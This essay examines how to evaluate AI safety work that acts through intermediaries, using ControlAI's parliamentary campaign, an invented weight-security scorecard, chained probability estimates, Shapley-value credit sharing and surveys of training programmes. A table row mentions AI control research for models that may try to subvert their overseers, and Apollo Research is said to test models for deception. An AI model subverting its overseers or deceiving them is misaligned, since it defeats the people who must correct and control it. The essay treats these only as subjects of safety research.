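# Measuring the Effectiveness of AI Safety Interventions That Work Through Other Actors

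## What it means for an AI safety intervention to work through others

AI safety is the effort to make harm from artificial intelligence less likely or less severe. These harms range from criminal misuse of a model to the loss of human control over systems far more capable than people. Most of those who work on the problem cannot reduce the risk themselves. Companies train the models and decide when to release them, and governments decide what the companies may do, so a charity, university group or campaigner has to get one of them to act differently. An *indirect intervention* is an activity that changes AI risk only or mainly by changing what someone else does. The *intermediary* is the company, government, researcher or public whose changed behavior affects the risk.

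Indirect work is hard to evaluate, and a charity that funds bed nets makes a useful comparison. The Against Malaria Foundation (2026) reports that it has funded about 472 million nets. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a Cochrane review of 23 randomised trials, pooled five trials with 200,833 participants and found that nets cut child deaths from all causes by 17 per cent, or 5.6 lives saved a year for every 1,000 children protected. The trials date from 1987 to 2001, and nets may work better in some places than in others, so the charity evaluator GiveWell looked for local evidence before it funded nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes how GiveWell compared child mortality in households that lived fairly near each other but on opposite sides of a province border, only one of which had recently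 received nets. GiveWell expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths. Nobody can count averted deaths directly, but survey teams can check whether households have nets, whether children sleep under them, and how many children die.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities), has much less evidence of its effect. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings that she gave to UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. By then, over 100 parliamentarians had backed a statement that refers to the risk of extinction from AI and asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counts 125 signatories by May 2026, after more than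 160 meetings, and estimates that roughly three staff did the briefing. lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that their data on the campaign came largely from ControlAI. Despite this connection, they leave open whether the support will turn into enacted policy. ControlAI can count signatures, but it cannot observe what the same legislators would have done without the meetings, or measure the effect on extinction risk by comparing countries where it briefed legislators with countries where it did not.

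The difference is one of degree. A net protects people only if families use it, so parents are intermediaries of a sort. But parents share the charity's aim, and surveyors can ask them who slept under a net. In the Congolese data, GiveWell found that more than 80 per cent of infants slept under a net just after a campaign and around 50 per cent did two years later. It attributes the fall to nets wearing out.

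### From activity to final outcome

Evaluators usually break an intervention into a chain of steps. For indirect work on AI risk the chain has five links:

- The *activity* is what the organisation does. ControlAI contacts legislators and asks to meet them.
- An *output* is what the organisation itself produces, such as a report, a course or a meeting. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, gives the group's output as 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices briefed by March 2026.
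- The *intermediary's response* is whatever the legislator then does: sign, ask for another meeting, or forget about it.
- An *intermediate outcome* is a change in an intermediary's beliefs, decisions or conduct.
- The *final outcome* is the change in the probability or severity of harm from AI, for whose sake the organisation does the work.

Development agencies use nearly the same scheme. The glossary in the World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* defines outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of outputs, usually changes in behaviour or organisations. A *theory of change* is an explicit account of how each step should lead to the next.

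A response is not always an intermediate outcome. A peer who has worried about AI for years may sign the statement on the day she first reads it, with little change in her views or conduct. lgonza tries to allow for this by reporting a conversion rate, about 48.5 per cent, that covers only politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting and excludes those who signed without a meeting. The correction is sensible, though some of the converts might have signed a few months later anyway.

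The chain can also run through several intermediaries. ControlAI describes its work as a funnel that leads from outreach to a briefing, a signature, a public statement and finally parliamentary action, all of which come before any AI company does anything differently. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote. Even if the amendment became law, a minister would still have to use the power and a company would have to obey.

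Governments also work through others. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, warns that other bodies typically deliver the policies that central government designs, in many cases through a long chain. But a ministry can often pay or instruct those bodies, while a campaign group has no such power over a legislator.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. GiveWell thinks 46 million of the 92 million nets that its grant should help to distribute would have reached people anyway, so the grant adds about half of what a simple count would suggest. Counterfactuals get harder to establish further along the chain. The Evaluation Cooperation Group's *A Note on "Impact" and "Impact Evaluation" in the Public Sector GPS*, a document for evaluators at development banks, explains that outside factors have more influence on higher-level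 outcomes, whereas close to the outputs a simple before-and-after comparison gives about the same answer as a full impact evaluation. For example, a legislator who had never heard the case for regulating superintelligence would probably not have heard it that week without ControlAI's briefing, but it is much harder to tell whether Parliament would have legislated without ControlAI's campaign.

A *proxy* is a quantity that someone measures in place of the outcome of interest. The number of signatories is a proxy for ControlAI's effect on AI risk, and it is useful only to the extent that the two are correlated.

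### The main kinds of indirect intervention

Much of the work to reduce AI risk from outside the companies that build the models falls into seven kinds. Each works through an intermediary, sometimes two, and has a figure that its practitioners or funders tend to track.

| Kind | Real example | Intermediary | Figure usually counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that companies must adopt | Redwood Research's work on AI control: ways to use a model safely even if it tries to subvert its overseers | AI developers | Papers and citations |
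| Training programmes | MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors | Trainees, then their employers | Alumni, and the share who work in the field |
| Advocacy for laws | ControlAI's briefings in the UK Parliament | Legislators, then AI companies | Meetings and signatories |
| Voluntary commitments | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 | The companies that sign | Signatory companies and published policies |
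| Audits and public scorecards | The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies | The graded companies | Grades |
| Export controls | US limits since October 2022 on sales of advanced chips to China | Chip makers and exporters, then Chinese AI developers | Chips or sales blocked |
| Communication to the public | ControlAI's online tool for writing to politicians | Members of the public, then legislators | Subscribers and emails sent |

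The counted figures measure different points on the chain, so they are hard to compare across kinds of intervention. A count of alumni is close to a pure output. Citations record a response, but mostly from other researchers rather than from the people at AI companies who would have to adopt a safety method. A blocked chip sale is already a change in an exporter's conduct, but it is still some way from the final outcome, because a developer who cannot buy one chip may rent it abroad, smuggle it or make do with another. Export controls are unusual because the intervening party is a government that can punish an exporter for ignoring it. The other six interventions rely mostly on persuasion, reputation or training.

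Under the voluntary Seoul commitments, AI companies promised to publish *safety frameworks*, documents in which a developer states how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. These frameworks are important for evaluating AI companies. Evaluators can easily count how many have been published, but it is hard to establish how a framework affects what its developer does.

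ControlAI's work with the public shows most clearly how much the choice of figure matters. Its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK, and the UK subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza estimates that these emails led directly to between five and ten signatures, or one for every thousand to two thousand emails. Reporting only the emails would exaggerate the campaign's effect, but reporting only the signatures could understate it, because García Martínez believes that letters from constituents also made the problem more salient to MPs and so made later meetings easier to get.

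### Three obstacles

The intermediary has its own aims. A UK parliamentarian often has between two and five staff, a constituency to look after and many campaigns asking for a signature. García Martínez recalls that staffers and MPs first told her nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She says recruitment became much easier after 40 to 50 had signed, as supporters introduced colleagues and MPs saw people they trusted taking part. She interprets this as understanding spreading through a network, but recruitment could also have become easier simply because signing had become safe, and the signatures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. The gap in aims is often wider with companies, since a safety measure may delay a product or help a competitor. A company that wants credit for a measure without these disadvantages has a reason to produce whatever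 the evaluator counts.

The same intermediary also hears from many others. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported from London in July that politicians increasingly thought it should, and described Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, as leading the effort through ControlAI. The campaign may well have contributed to this shift, but García Martínez herself names two other causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The government also faces pressure in the opposite direction. Using UK transparency records for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. These records omit meetings with backbenchers and peers, on whom ControlAI concentrates, but the count gives some idea of how much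 the same government hears from others.

People who study advocacy in other fields regard this crowding as normal in politics. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares two long, well-funded American campaigns that used similar methods. One ended in the health care reform of 2010. The other sought a cap-and-trade law to limit carbon emissions, and its bill never reached the Senate floor. The essay argues that the difference may have been mainly luck, that opponents adapt to whatever tactic worked last time, and that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation. It concludes that evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible, and that funders should judge organisations and whole portfolios of grants. Two campaigns are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. It is much more plausible for the passage of a national law than for the early links of the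 chain, where it seems too strong because an evaluator can at least check whether briefed legislators know or do anything that unbriefed ones do not.

The final outcome these interventions aim to prevent is rare or has never occurred. About 70,000 people died of malaria in the Democratic Republic of Congo last year, according to the Against Malaria Foundation, and deaths this frequent let researchers detect the effect of bed nets. Even so, the Cochrane estimate of a 17 per cent reduction comes from trials with 200,000 participants. Researchers have no such record for human extinction, and no second world to use as a comparison group. Lesser harms from AI, such as fraud and deepfakes, happen often enough to measure, but it is unclear how far an intervention that reduces them also reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

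### An invented example: the weight-security scorecard

A hypothetical non-profit publishes a yearly scorecard of how well ten AI companies protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model where the developer can't monitor it, and can try to train away its safeguards. The non-profit wants to make theft, and the misuse that could follow, less likely.

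Three researchers read each company's published security policies and send it a questionnaire. They then score the company from 0 to 100, giving points for measures such as limiting how many employees can copy the weights, logging every access, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. Each January the non-profit publishes the ten scores in ranked order. The companies are the intermediaries. Customers, investors, journalists and regulators also read the scorecard, and any of them may pressure a low-ranked company.

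The research and scoring are the activity, and the published scorecard is the output. The response the non-profit hopes for is that a security team uses a poor score to win a larger budget. The intermediate outcome would be tighter control over who can access the weights, and the final outcome would be a lower probability of theft and of harm from a stolen model.

The average score rises from 40 in the scorecard's first edition to 60 in the third. By then, journalists have mentioned the scorecard in about 200 articles, and two companies quote their rank in sales material. The researchers have never inspected a data centre, and they do not know how many attempted thefts the ten companies faced in any of the three years or whether any succeeded.

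## Causal pathways from an activity to a change in risk

The non-profit behind the weight-security scorecard could plan its year around sending out the questionnaire, scoring ten companies, and publishing the results in January. The staff could complete that plan without making weight theft any less likely. A theory of change is a set of causal claims about what happens after the staff have done their work, and each claim can be false. One claim is that a company with a poor score will be more likely to tighten access to its weights than it would have been without the score.

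Evaluators often draw such claims as boxes joined by arrows. Mayne (2017), in *Théories du changement*, reserves the term "theory of change" for a diagram that also gives the conditions under which each arrow holds. His example is a programme that teaches mothers about healthy food so that their children eat better. The programme fails if husbands and mothers-in-law decide what the children eat. Similarly, security staff at an AI company may agree with every line of the scorecard but have no say over the budget.

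### What to state for every step

*Making predictions of programme success more reliable* (Cartwright, Charlton and colleagues, 2020) recommends writing four things next to each arrow: the principle that explains why one event tends to produce the next, the other factors that must be present, what could derail the step, and any safeguards against that. Its examples of failure mostly involve missing factors that someone could have checked for. One programme paid parents to take their children to clinics, but the clinics did not exist. California passed a law to cut class sizes by the next school year, although many people could see that there would not be enough teachers or classrooms.

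For indirect work on AI risk, a usable theory states who must act at each step, why they would, by when, and what would show that the step had failed. The reasons need the most care because the intermediary has its own aims. The date matters because without one, a step that has not happened yet never counts as a failure. For the scorecard, the entries might look like this:

| Step | Who must act, and why | By when | Sign of failure |
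|---|---|---|---|
| A poor score leads to a decision to improve | Senior managers, because customers or regulators ask about the score | Six months after publication | Managers at low-scoring companies approve no new security work |
| The company carries out the decision | Security engineers, because managers give them time and money | A year after the decision | Employees can still copy the weights without approval |
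| The new controls make theft less likely | Would-be thieves, who give up or fail because the old routes no longer work | Once the controls are running | Hired testers still reach the weights |
| Fewer thefts mean less serious harm | People who would have misused the stolen model, because they have no good substitute | While the model is still among the most capable | Anyone can download an equally capable model |

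A real scorecard of AI companies had trouble before the first of these steps. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* announced a website where one unfunded person graded developers on their safety practices. A commenter asked about its theory of change and guessed that it aimed to pressure the companies, which would require public attention. The site's creator replied that the original goal had involved attention, that the project was not on track to get it, and that the launch was largely a way to collect feedback. Because the original goal was observable, the creator could see before the launch that the project was falling short. The invented scorecard has received more attention, with about 200 press articles, but this coverage is only useful if it reaches someone with influence over a company.

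### The arithmetic of one path

Suppose the non-profit puts a number on each step, for one company over one year:

- The scorecard raises the chance that the company decides to improve its security by 0.3. Estimating this requires a comparison with what the company would have done anyway.
- The company carries out such a decision with probability 0.5.
- The improvement cuts the yearly chance of theft by 0.01, for example from 0.03 to 0.02.
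- A theft leads to serious harm with probability 0.1.

Along a single path, the effect is the product of the effects of the steps:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00015

The scorecard therefore lowers the chance of serious harm by 0.00015 per company per year. Across ten similar companies, the reduction is 0.0015 per year, or about one serious harm prevented every 667 years. But if we assume that a serious harm costs $10 billion, the scorecard prevents expected losses of $15 million a year, which is probably far more than three researchers cost.

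Each factor has to be conditional on the earlier ones. The 0.5 is the share of security decisions that companies carry out, among those that managers made because of the scorecard. That share may be lower than the share for all security decisions, because a company that wants to quiet journalists may do less than one whose engineers had already asked for the change. The 0.1 likewise applies to the thefts that the new controls prevent, which may be less dangerous than other thefts if the controls stop only careless thieves.

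Errors in the four factors also multiply. Halving all four divides the product by sixteen, to about 0.0000094, and the expected benefit for ten companies falls from $15 million to under $1 million. Doubling all four raises the benefit to $240 million. These extremes require all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so four typical errors of a factor of two combine into an error of about a factor of four. But if one enthusiastic employee supplies all four numbers, that person is quite likely to be too optimistic about each.

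Halving any one of these factors halves the product, but some are much harder to estimate than others. Learning how much the controls reduce theft would take skilled testers and records of attempted break-ins that companies keep private. The chance that a theft leads to serious harm may be impossible to measure. It is much easier to check whether companies carry out their decisions. Suppose four companies promise to restrict access to their weights, and a year later only one can demonstrate that it has done so. The estimate for that step would drop from 0.5 to 0.25, halving the product to 0.000075, though such a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty.

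The drawback is that this factor can't raise the estimate much. A probability of 0.5 can at most double, whereas the chance that a theft leads to serious harm, guessed at 0.1, could in principle be up to ten times as high. This factor would still be the natural place to start if the non-profit suspects that companies carry out almost none of their promises, because the product would then be close to zero for any plausible values of the other factors.

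### Several paths

The scorecard may also work through regulators. If it raises the chance of a rule requiring better controls by 0.05, a company obeys with probability 0.8, and the last two steps are as before, this path contributes 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00004. The sum over both paths is then 0.00019. The true total would be somewhat lower because the paths overlap, and a rule does little to reduce risk at a company that has already adopted the controls it requires.

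An evaluator who measures only one step can divide the total effect into the part that passes through that step and the rest. *Using path analysis to test theory of change* (Bick, Buxton and colleagues, 2021) did this for a sanitation programme in Maputo, Mozambique. The programme built shared latrines for groups of households called compounds, and sent local organisations to train residents and promote hygiene. Its managers expected residents to form sanitation committees and repair funds, which would keep the latrines in good condition. The researchers surveyed compounds with and without the new latrines at least two years after construction.

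In compounds of up to 20 people, the programme raised the probability of a clean latrine by 0.40. One path, which ended with residents cleaning more often, had four steps with estimated effects of 0.87, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.19, which multiply to only 0.004. The other 0.39 was a direct effect of the new latrines, meaning that it passed through none of the measured steps. Across compounds of all sizes, only 16 per cent of those with new latrines had a committee and 4 per cent had a repair fund. But 86 per cent of the new latrines were clean, against 45 per cent of the old ones, so an evaluator who counted committees would have wrongly judged the programme a failure.

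Paths can also have a negative sign. In the larger compounds, the programme lowered the probability of finding signs of soap use by 0.16, an effect that Bick and colleagues associate with the hygiene visits. Their division into paths is less certain than it looks, because the trial did not assign latrines at random and the researchers reconstructed the theory of change with the programme's managers afterwards. If tidier residents were more likely both to attend training and to clean, the coefficients would mix the effect of training with that of tidiness.

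Some of the scorecard's effect could similarly go unmeasured. An engineer might read the questionnaire, notice a gap and close it before the non-profit publishes any score. How much such effects matter depends on what the non-profit uses the scores for.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people think that multiplying guessed probabilities for each step makes almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online explainer, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

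Arbital's explainer says that a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable, and that Silver more likely went wrong in his estimates for the later stages. If Trump gets through the first four stages, he is probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chance of passing the fifth should be higher too. People find it hard to adjust their estimates this much for a success they have only imagined. They also forget other routes to the outcome, and they tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can push the result towards zero by splitting the process into more stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom the explainer quotes, thinks the whole method is doomed.

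I think that goes too far, because the multiplication itself is correct: the probability that several things all happen equals the product of their conditional probabilities. The trouble comes from using the wrong numbers, and it need not always make the answer too low. Suppose that five of the ten AI companies are responsive to the scorecard and five are not. It raises the chance of a decision by 0.5 at the responsive companies and 0.1 at the others. The averages can stay at 0.3 for the decision and 0.5 for carrying it out while the result changes a great deal:

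| How the steps are related | Responsive companies | Other companies | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive companies carry out more | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.23 |
| No relation | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Responsive companies carry out less | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.07 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.15 in every case. This understates the effect by about a third if the companies that respond most also follow through most, which is the pattern critics of the method have in mind. But it is more than twice the true effect if the scorecard mainly influences companies that care about publicity and do little afterwards. That second pattern seems a serious possibility for work that relies on reputation, because companies that care about security for its own sake might have improved without the scorecard.

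*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) defends estimating the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Yudkowsky had called jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work an egregious case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Jefftk replies that he did use conditional probabilities and saw only one route worth counting. He also points out that two alleged failures are little evidence of how the method usually performs. Businesses routinely estimate how many people will pass each step of a sales funnel, and in his view they do much better that way than by guessing the overall rate. This is decent evidence for multiplying steps when someone can count how often each one succeeds. ControlAI can do this for the steps from briefing to signature, but not for those from a signature to a lower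 risk of extinction.

An estimate will be too low if it leaves out alternative routes and too high if it includes invented ones. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* is about the second error. If a supporter lists ten independent routes and gives each a 5 per cent chance of success, which sounds modest, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent.

A causal story can mislead even without numbers, because people sometimes judge a detailed account more likely than one of its parts (the conjunction fallacy). Adding details cannot make the whole account more probable. "The scorecard shifts industry norms, and better norms prevent theft" sounds plausible until someone has to specify which manager does what. Rogers (2008) reports a more basic objection from Daniel Stufflebeam, who thought theory-based evaluation made little sense because of its assumptions about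 the variables and interactions involved in running a project. When steps are this uncertain, multiplying their estimates is more useful for finding the weak step than for the final value.

### The UK guidance

The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (July 2025 version) is for evaluating the government's own uses of AI, such as a chatbot on an official website. Much of its advice on theories of change also applies to work on reducing catastrophic risk or influencing the companies that build AI, though it was not written for that work. It advises evaluators to describe the problem, the intended effects and the people affected, then explain the mechanisms, including the main actors and the conditions for success. They should also list the assumptions and the strength of the evidence for each, the possible unintended effects, and relevant changes in the wider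 context. If a key assumption has little evidence behind it, the evaluation should try to supply some. The guidance also suggests "pre-mortem" sessions, in which participants imagine that the intervention has failed and propose reasons why.

The UK Government tells evaluators to consider experiments first. Evaluators might randomise who gets an AI tool, when people get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Experiments work best when the population and outcome are well defined, the intervention is stable, the sample is large enough, and there is no ethical objection. Quasi-experimental methods build a comparison group without random assignment, for example when a department has already rolled out the tool. Theory-based methods, which gather evidence for and against the steps of a theory of change, suit complex systems, unpredictable outcomes, and questions about how and for whom something works.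 They do not aim to measure the size of the effect precisely, and evaluators can combine them with the other methods.

This preference for experiments makes sense for a department that controls who can log in to its software. The scorecard covers only ten companies, all of which can read the same scores, and its publisher has no record of thefts. The publisher therefore could not run a useful experiment on theft, though it might be able to run one on an earlier step in the causal pathway.

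One of the guidance's invented case studies contains a weak inference. Grant officers using an AI system that flags suspicious applications reject 10 per cent of about 20,000 applications, while officers without the system reject 5 per cent of a similar number. Since evaluators cannot directly observe which rejections were right, they compare the share overturned on appeal and find no difference. The UK Government concludes that the extra 1,000 rejections did not come at the expense of more legitimate applications. But officers with the system reject twice as many applications, so an equal share overturned means twice as many mistakes. If 10 per cent of rejections are overturned in both groups, officers wrongly reject 100 applications without the system and 200 with it.

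### Testing a published theory of change

PauseAI, a volunteer campaign, wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its *Theory of Change* describes two routes to a pause, both starting from recruiting members, protesting, lobbying and informing the public. In the first, a few countries would initiate a treaty and others would join. In the second, the halt would come from one of three companies on which the supply of AI chips depends: Nvidia, which designs them; TSMC, which makes them; or ASML, which supplies TSMC's lithography machines.

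It is clear who must act on each route, but less clear why they would. PauseAI describes the core problem as politicians' lack of information and emotional understanding, but also says that politicians who understood the risks might still refuse to slow down because of AI's economic and strategic benefits. If so, even a perfect briefing would leave those incentives in place. PauseAI answers that the pause must be international, so that no country falls behind by stopping alone. This gives a worried government a reason to propose talks, which require little of it, but gives the country in the lead much less reason to sign an agreement.

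The role of the public is also uncertain. PauseAI says most people already want slower AI development, so a lack of public support doesn't explain the absence of a pause. But it also lists public support among the things a treaty requires. Both claims could be true if people tell pollsters they want slower development but vote on other issues. In that case, the campaign should track how much weight voters give to AI, because a rise in the share who agree would be weak evidence of progress.

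The supply-chain route depends on a weaker step, PauseAI's claim that the whole AI industry would pause if any one of the three companies did. Stopping the supply of new chips would limit growth, but developers could keep training models on the chips they already have. The three companies would also lose sales by pausing, so the plan includes lobbying governments that have leverage over them. The two routes are therefore less independent than they look, because a failure to persuade governments would damage both.

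The theory gives no dates for these steps and no signs by which a supporter could recognise failure. If no treaty exists in 2030, members could disagree about whether the campaign has failed or needs more time, and the theory would give them no way to decide. PauseAI could easily fix this by stating how many governments should have called for treaty talks by the end of 2027, and what it would do differently if none had.

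## Counterfactual effects and shared credit

The *counterfactual effect* of an intervention is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome that would have occurred without it. Suppose five of the ten companies decide to improve how they protect their weights in the year after the weight-security scorecard comes out, but two of the five had already budgeted for the work and would have done it anyway. The scorecard's effect is then five minus two, or three companies in ten.

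This is the 0.3 that the non-profit assigned to the first step of its causal path. If it had used the raw count of five in ten, it would have estimated an expected benefit of $25 million a year instead of $15 million.

An evaluator can observe only what happened with the intervention, not what would have happened without it. A before-and-after count assumes that nothing would have changed without the intervention. If the intervention is a safety scorecard, for example, the method counts every improvement made after publication as an effect of the scorecard. In a field where most things are growing anyway, this usually overstates the effect. It can also understate the effect, because if a company was about to cut its security team and kept it because of a poor score, a before-and-after count shows no change.

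The scorecard's effect also depends on when the companies would have acted without it. Suppose one of the three would have made the same decision a year later. Over five years, the scorecard then adds five years of better protection at each of two companies and one year at the third, or 11 company-years. Counting all five companies for the full five years would give 25.

### Two groups and one law

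Counterfactual effects are counterintuitive when several groups push for the same result. Suppose groups A and B both campaign for a bill, and it passes.

If either group's work would have been enough, then neither A nor B individually made a difference, because the other would have got the bill through alone. Yet if neither had worked on it, there would be no law. If instead the bill needed both groups, it would have failed without A or without B, so each can correctly claim the whole law as its effect. A funder who adds up the claims in their two annual reports will then count the same law twice.

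In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what several parties achieve together. Imagine that the groups arrive one at a time, and write down how much each adds when it arrives. A group's *Shapley value* is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of arrival. With two groups there are only two orders:

| | If A arrives first | If B arrives first | Shapley value of each | Counterfactual effect of each |
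|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either group is enough | A adds 1, B adds 0 | B adds 1, A adds 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The bill needs both | A adds 0, B adds 1 | B adds 0, A adds 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The same method works for probabilities. Suppose the bill has a 0.4 chance of passing with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, 0.9 with both and none with neither. A adds 0.4 if it arrives first and 0.7 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. B adds 0.2 if it arrives first and 0.5 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.9, the bill's chance of passing with both groups. Their counterfactual effects are 0.7 and 0.5, which sum to 1.2.

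Shapley values are attractive mainly because they always add up to the joint result. They also give equal credit to groups that contribute equally, and none to a group that adds nothing regardless of the order in which groups join. Because the shares add up to the total, using them can stop donors from overspending. Suppose a law is worth $10 million and needs the work of two groups, each of which has its own donor and costs $6 million. If each donor expects the other to pay, each sees a $10 million benefit for $6 million, and together they spend $12 million on something worth $10 million. A donor who counted only half the law's value would see a $5 million benefit for $6 million and decide not to fund the work.

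The reply is that a donor's next decision should depend on what the next donation changes. If both groups are needed and B's donor has already spent $6 million, A's donor can secure a law worth $10 million for another $6 million. Refusing because A's fair share is only $5 million would let the bill fail and waste what B's donor spent. But if either group is enough and B already has its money, a donation to A changes nothing. A's Shapley value is one half in both cases, but its donor should give only in the first, so donors cannot use Shapley values to decide what to fund next.

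Marginal effects also have a weakness, because they depend on a forecast of what everyone else will do. If either group could get the bill passed alone and each donor assumes the other will pay, neither pays and the bill fails. Donors who can talk to each other should first decide together which groups to fund. Shapley values are then a reasonable way to split the cost or the credit. A donor acting alone does better to estimate the marginal effect.

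Shapley values also depend on whom the evaluator counts. Suppose either group could get the bill passed, but only if a particular MP sponsors it. If the MP counts as a participant, her Shapley value is two thirds and each group's falls from one half to one sixth. Indirect work always has an intermediary who could be given a share of the credit in this way. The evaluator must also guess what every combination of participants would have achieved. Ten groups have 1,024 combinations, only one of which can be observed, and good evidence about who influenced even a single law is hard to get.

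The founding of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has the same structure. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) quotes its founder, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without the training programme MATS. He also credits personal grants, which ended his worries about whether AI safety was a financially responsible choice, and philanthropists who provided starting capital. If all three were necessary, the funder of each can truthfully claim full counterfactual credit for Apollo. Their Shapley values, however, would be a third each, or a quarter each if Hobbhahn counts as a participant.

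### Replaceability

*Replaceability* is the extent to which someone or something else would have filled the same place. Suppose a training programme helps Ana get a research job, where her work is worth 10 units a year, and the runner-up's work would have been worth 8. If the runner-up leaves the field, the gain is 2 units a year. If the runner-up takes another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, the gain is nearly the full 10. The programme's effect is this gain minus the value of any safety work Ana would have done without it.

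If a second funder would have supported the same project, the first funder's grant frees the second funder's money. The grant's effect is then whatever the second funder funds instead, which could be a project nearly as good or something useless.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety, argues that a placement makes the field bigger only if (1) the person would not otherwise have entered it and (2) nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the role. Surveys of trainees can provide evidence on the first condition. Testing the second requires asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes she audited had published anything on it. The closest evidence she found was from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which reported that 15 of its headhunting placements involved candidates the employer was not otherwise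 considering.

How easily employers could replace a trainee probably depends on the job. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, which argues for working on recruitment and training, claims that the gap between the best and second-best candidates is often large, even for jobs that attract hundreds of applicants. If so, a programme that supplies the best candidate has a large effect. But the charity also cites an estimate from two organisations in the field that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in other kinds of fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring needs, reports a strong supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them.

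According to 80,000 Hours, a round of one institute's policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, while its advertisement for someone to help run the fellowship drew only a few qualified ones. An extra junior researcher is therefore likely to displace someone similar, while an extra research manager or operations lead is not. Employers could check this with records they already hold, such as how long vacancies stay open and how often they are readvertised. They could also ask each hiring manager what would have happened if the successful candidate hadn't applied.

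Even a programme whose trainees are all replaceable might make hiring easier for employers. Its admissions staff have already screened many applicants, so employers who trust the staff's judgement can spend less on their own searches. This benefit is much smaller than that of adding a new researcher.

### What people remember

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed people in 2020 and again in 2023 about what had led them to their careers. The 2023 respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations as well as promising people early in their careers. One question asked them to list, without prompts, the four most important influences on their current path, which could be anything, including "my partner".

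The results table in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* covers 329 responses. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team was funding. University groups came up most often (82 responses, 25 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours (66, 20 per cent) and a series of effective altruism conferences (38, 12 per cent). Six people named MATS, which was still young. Most of the influences dated from 2020 to 2022.

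The survey answers are decent evidence that the programmes matter to people who end up in the field, since they make it unlikely that career choices are too random for any programme to have a noticeable effect. They are much weaker evidence of a counterfactual effect. Each respondent could list four influences, and a person who needed all four would be counted as a full success in four annual reports. Someone who would have entered the field by another route could also give the same answers.

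The survey also missed people who took a course and lost interest, or were put off by a bad first meeting, because it reached only those in or near the field. A group that persuaded 80 of the 100 students it met would score the same as one that persuaded 80 of 1,000 and put off the other 920. Memory is selective too, and people who are happy in their work may give too much credit to the event that makes the best story.

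Coefficient Giving ran the survey and had paid for the programmes. Its staff found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose work was being assessed. The member of the capacity-building team who published the results acknowledges this, warns that respondents may have had the funder's grantees in mind, and says that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data. 80,000 Hours, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, cites the survey as evidence that recruitment works but mentions none of these caveats in its main text.

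### In the field, or in the field because of the programme

BlueDot Impact runs courses on AI safety. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* is unusual because it tries to separate the alumni who work in the field because of the course from the others who work in it. BlueDot received 450 applications in 2022 and offered places to 342 people, at a cost of roughly £440 per student. Its staff judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024, after searching for the alumni online and surveying them, they concluded that 123 were working on it more or less full-time.

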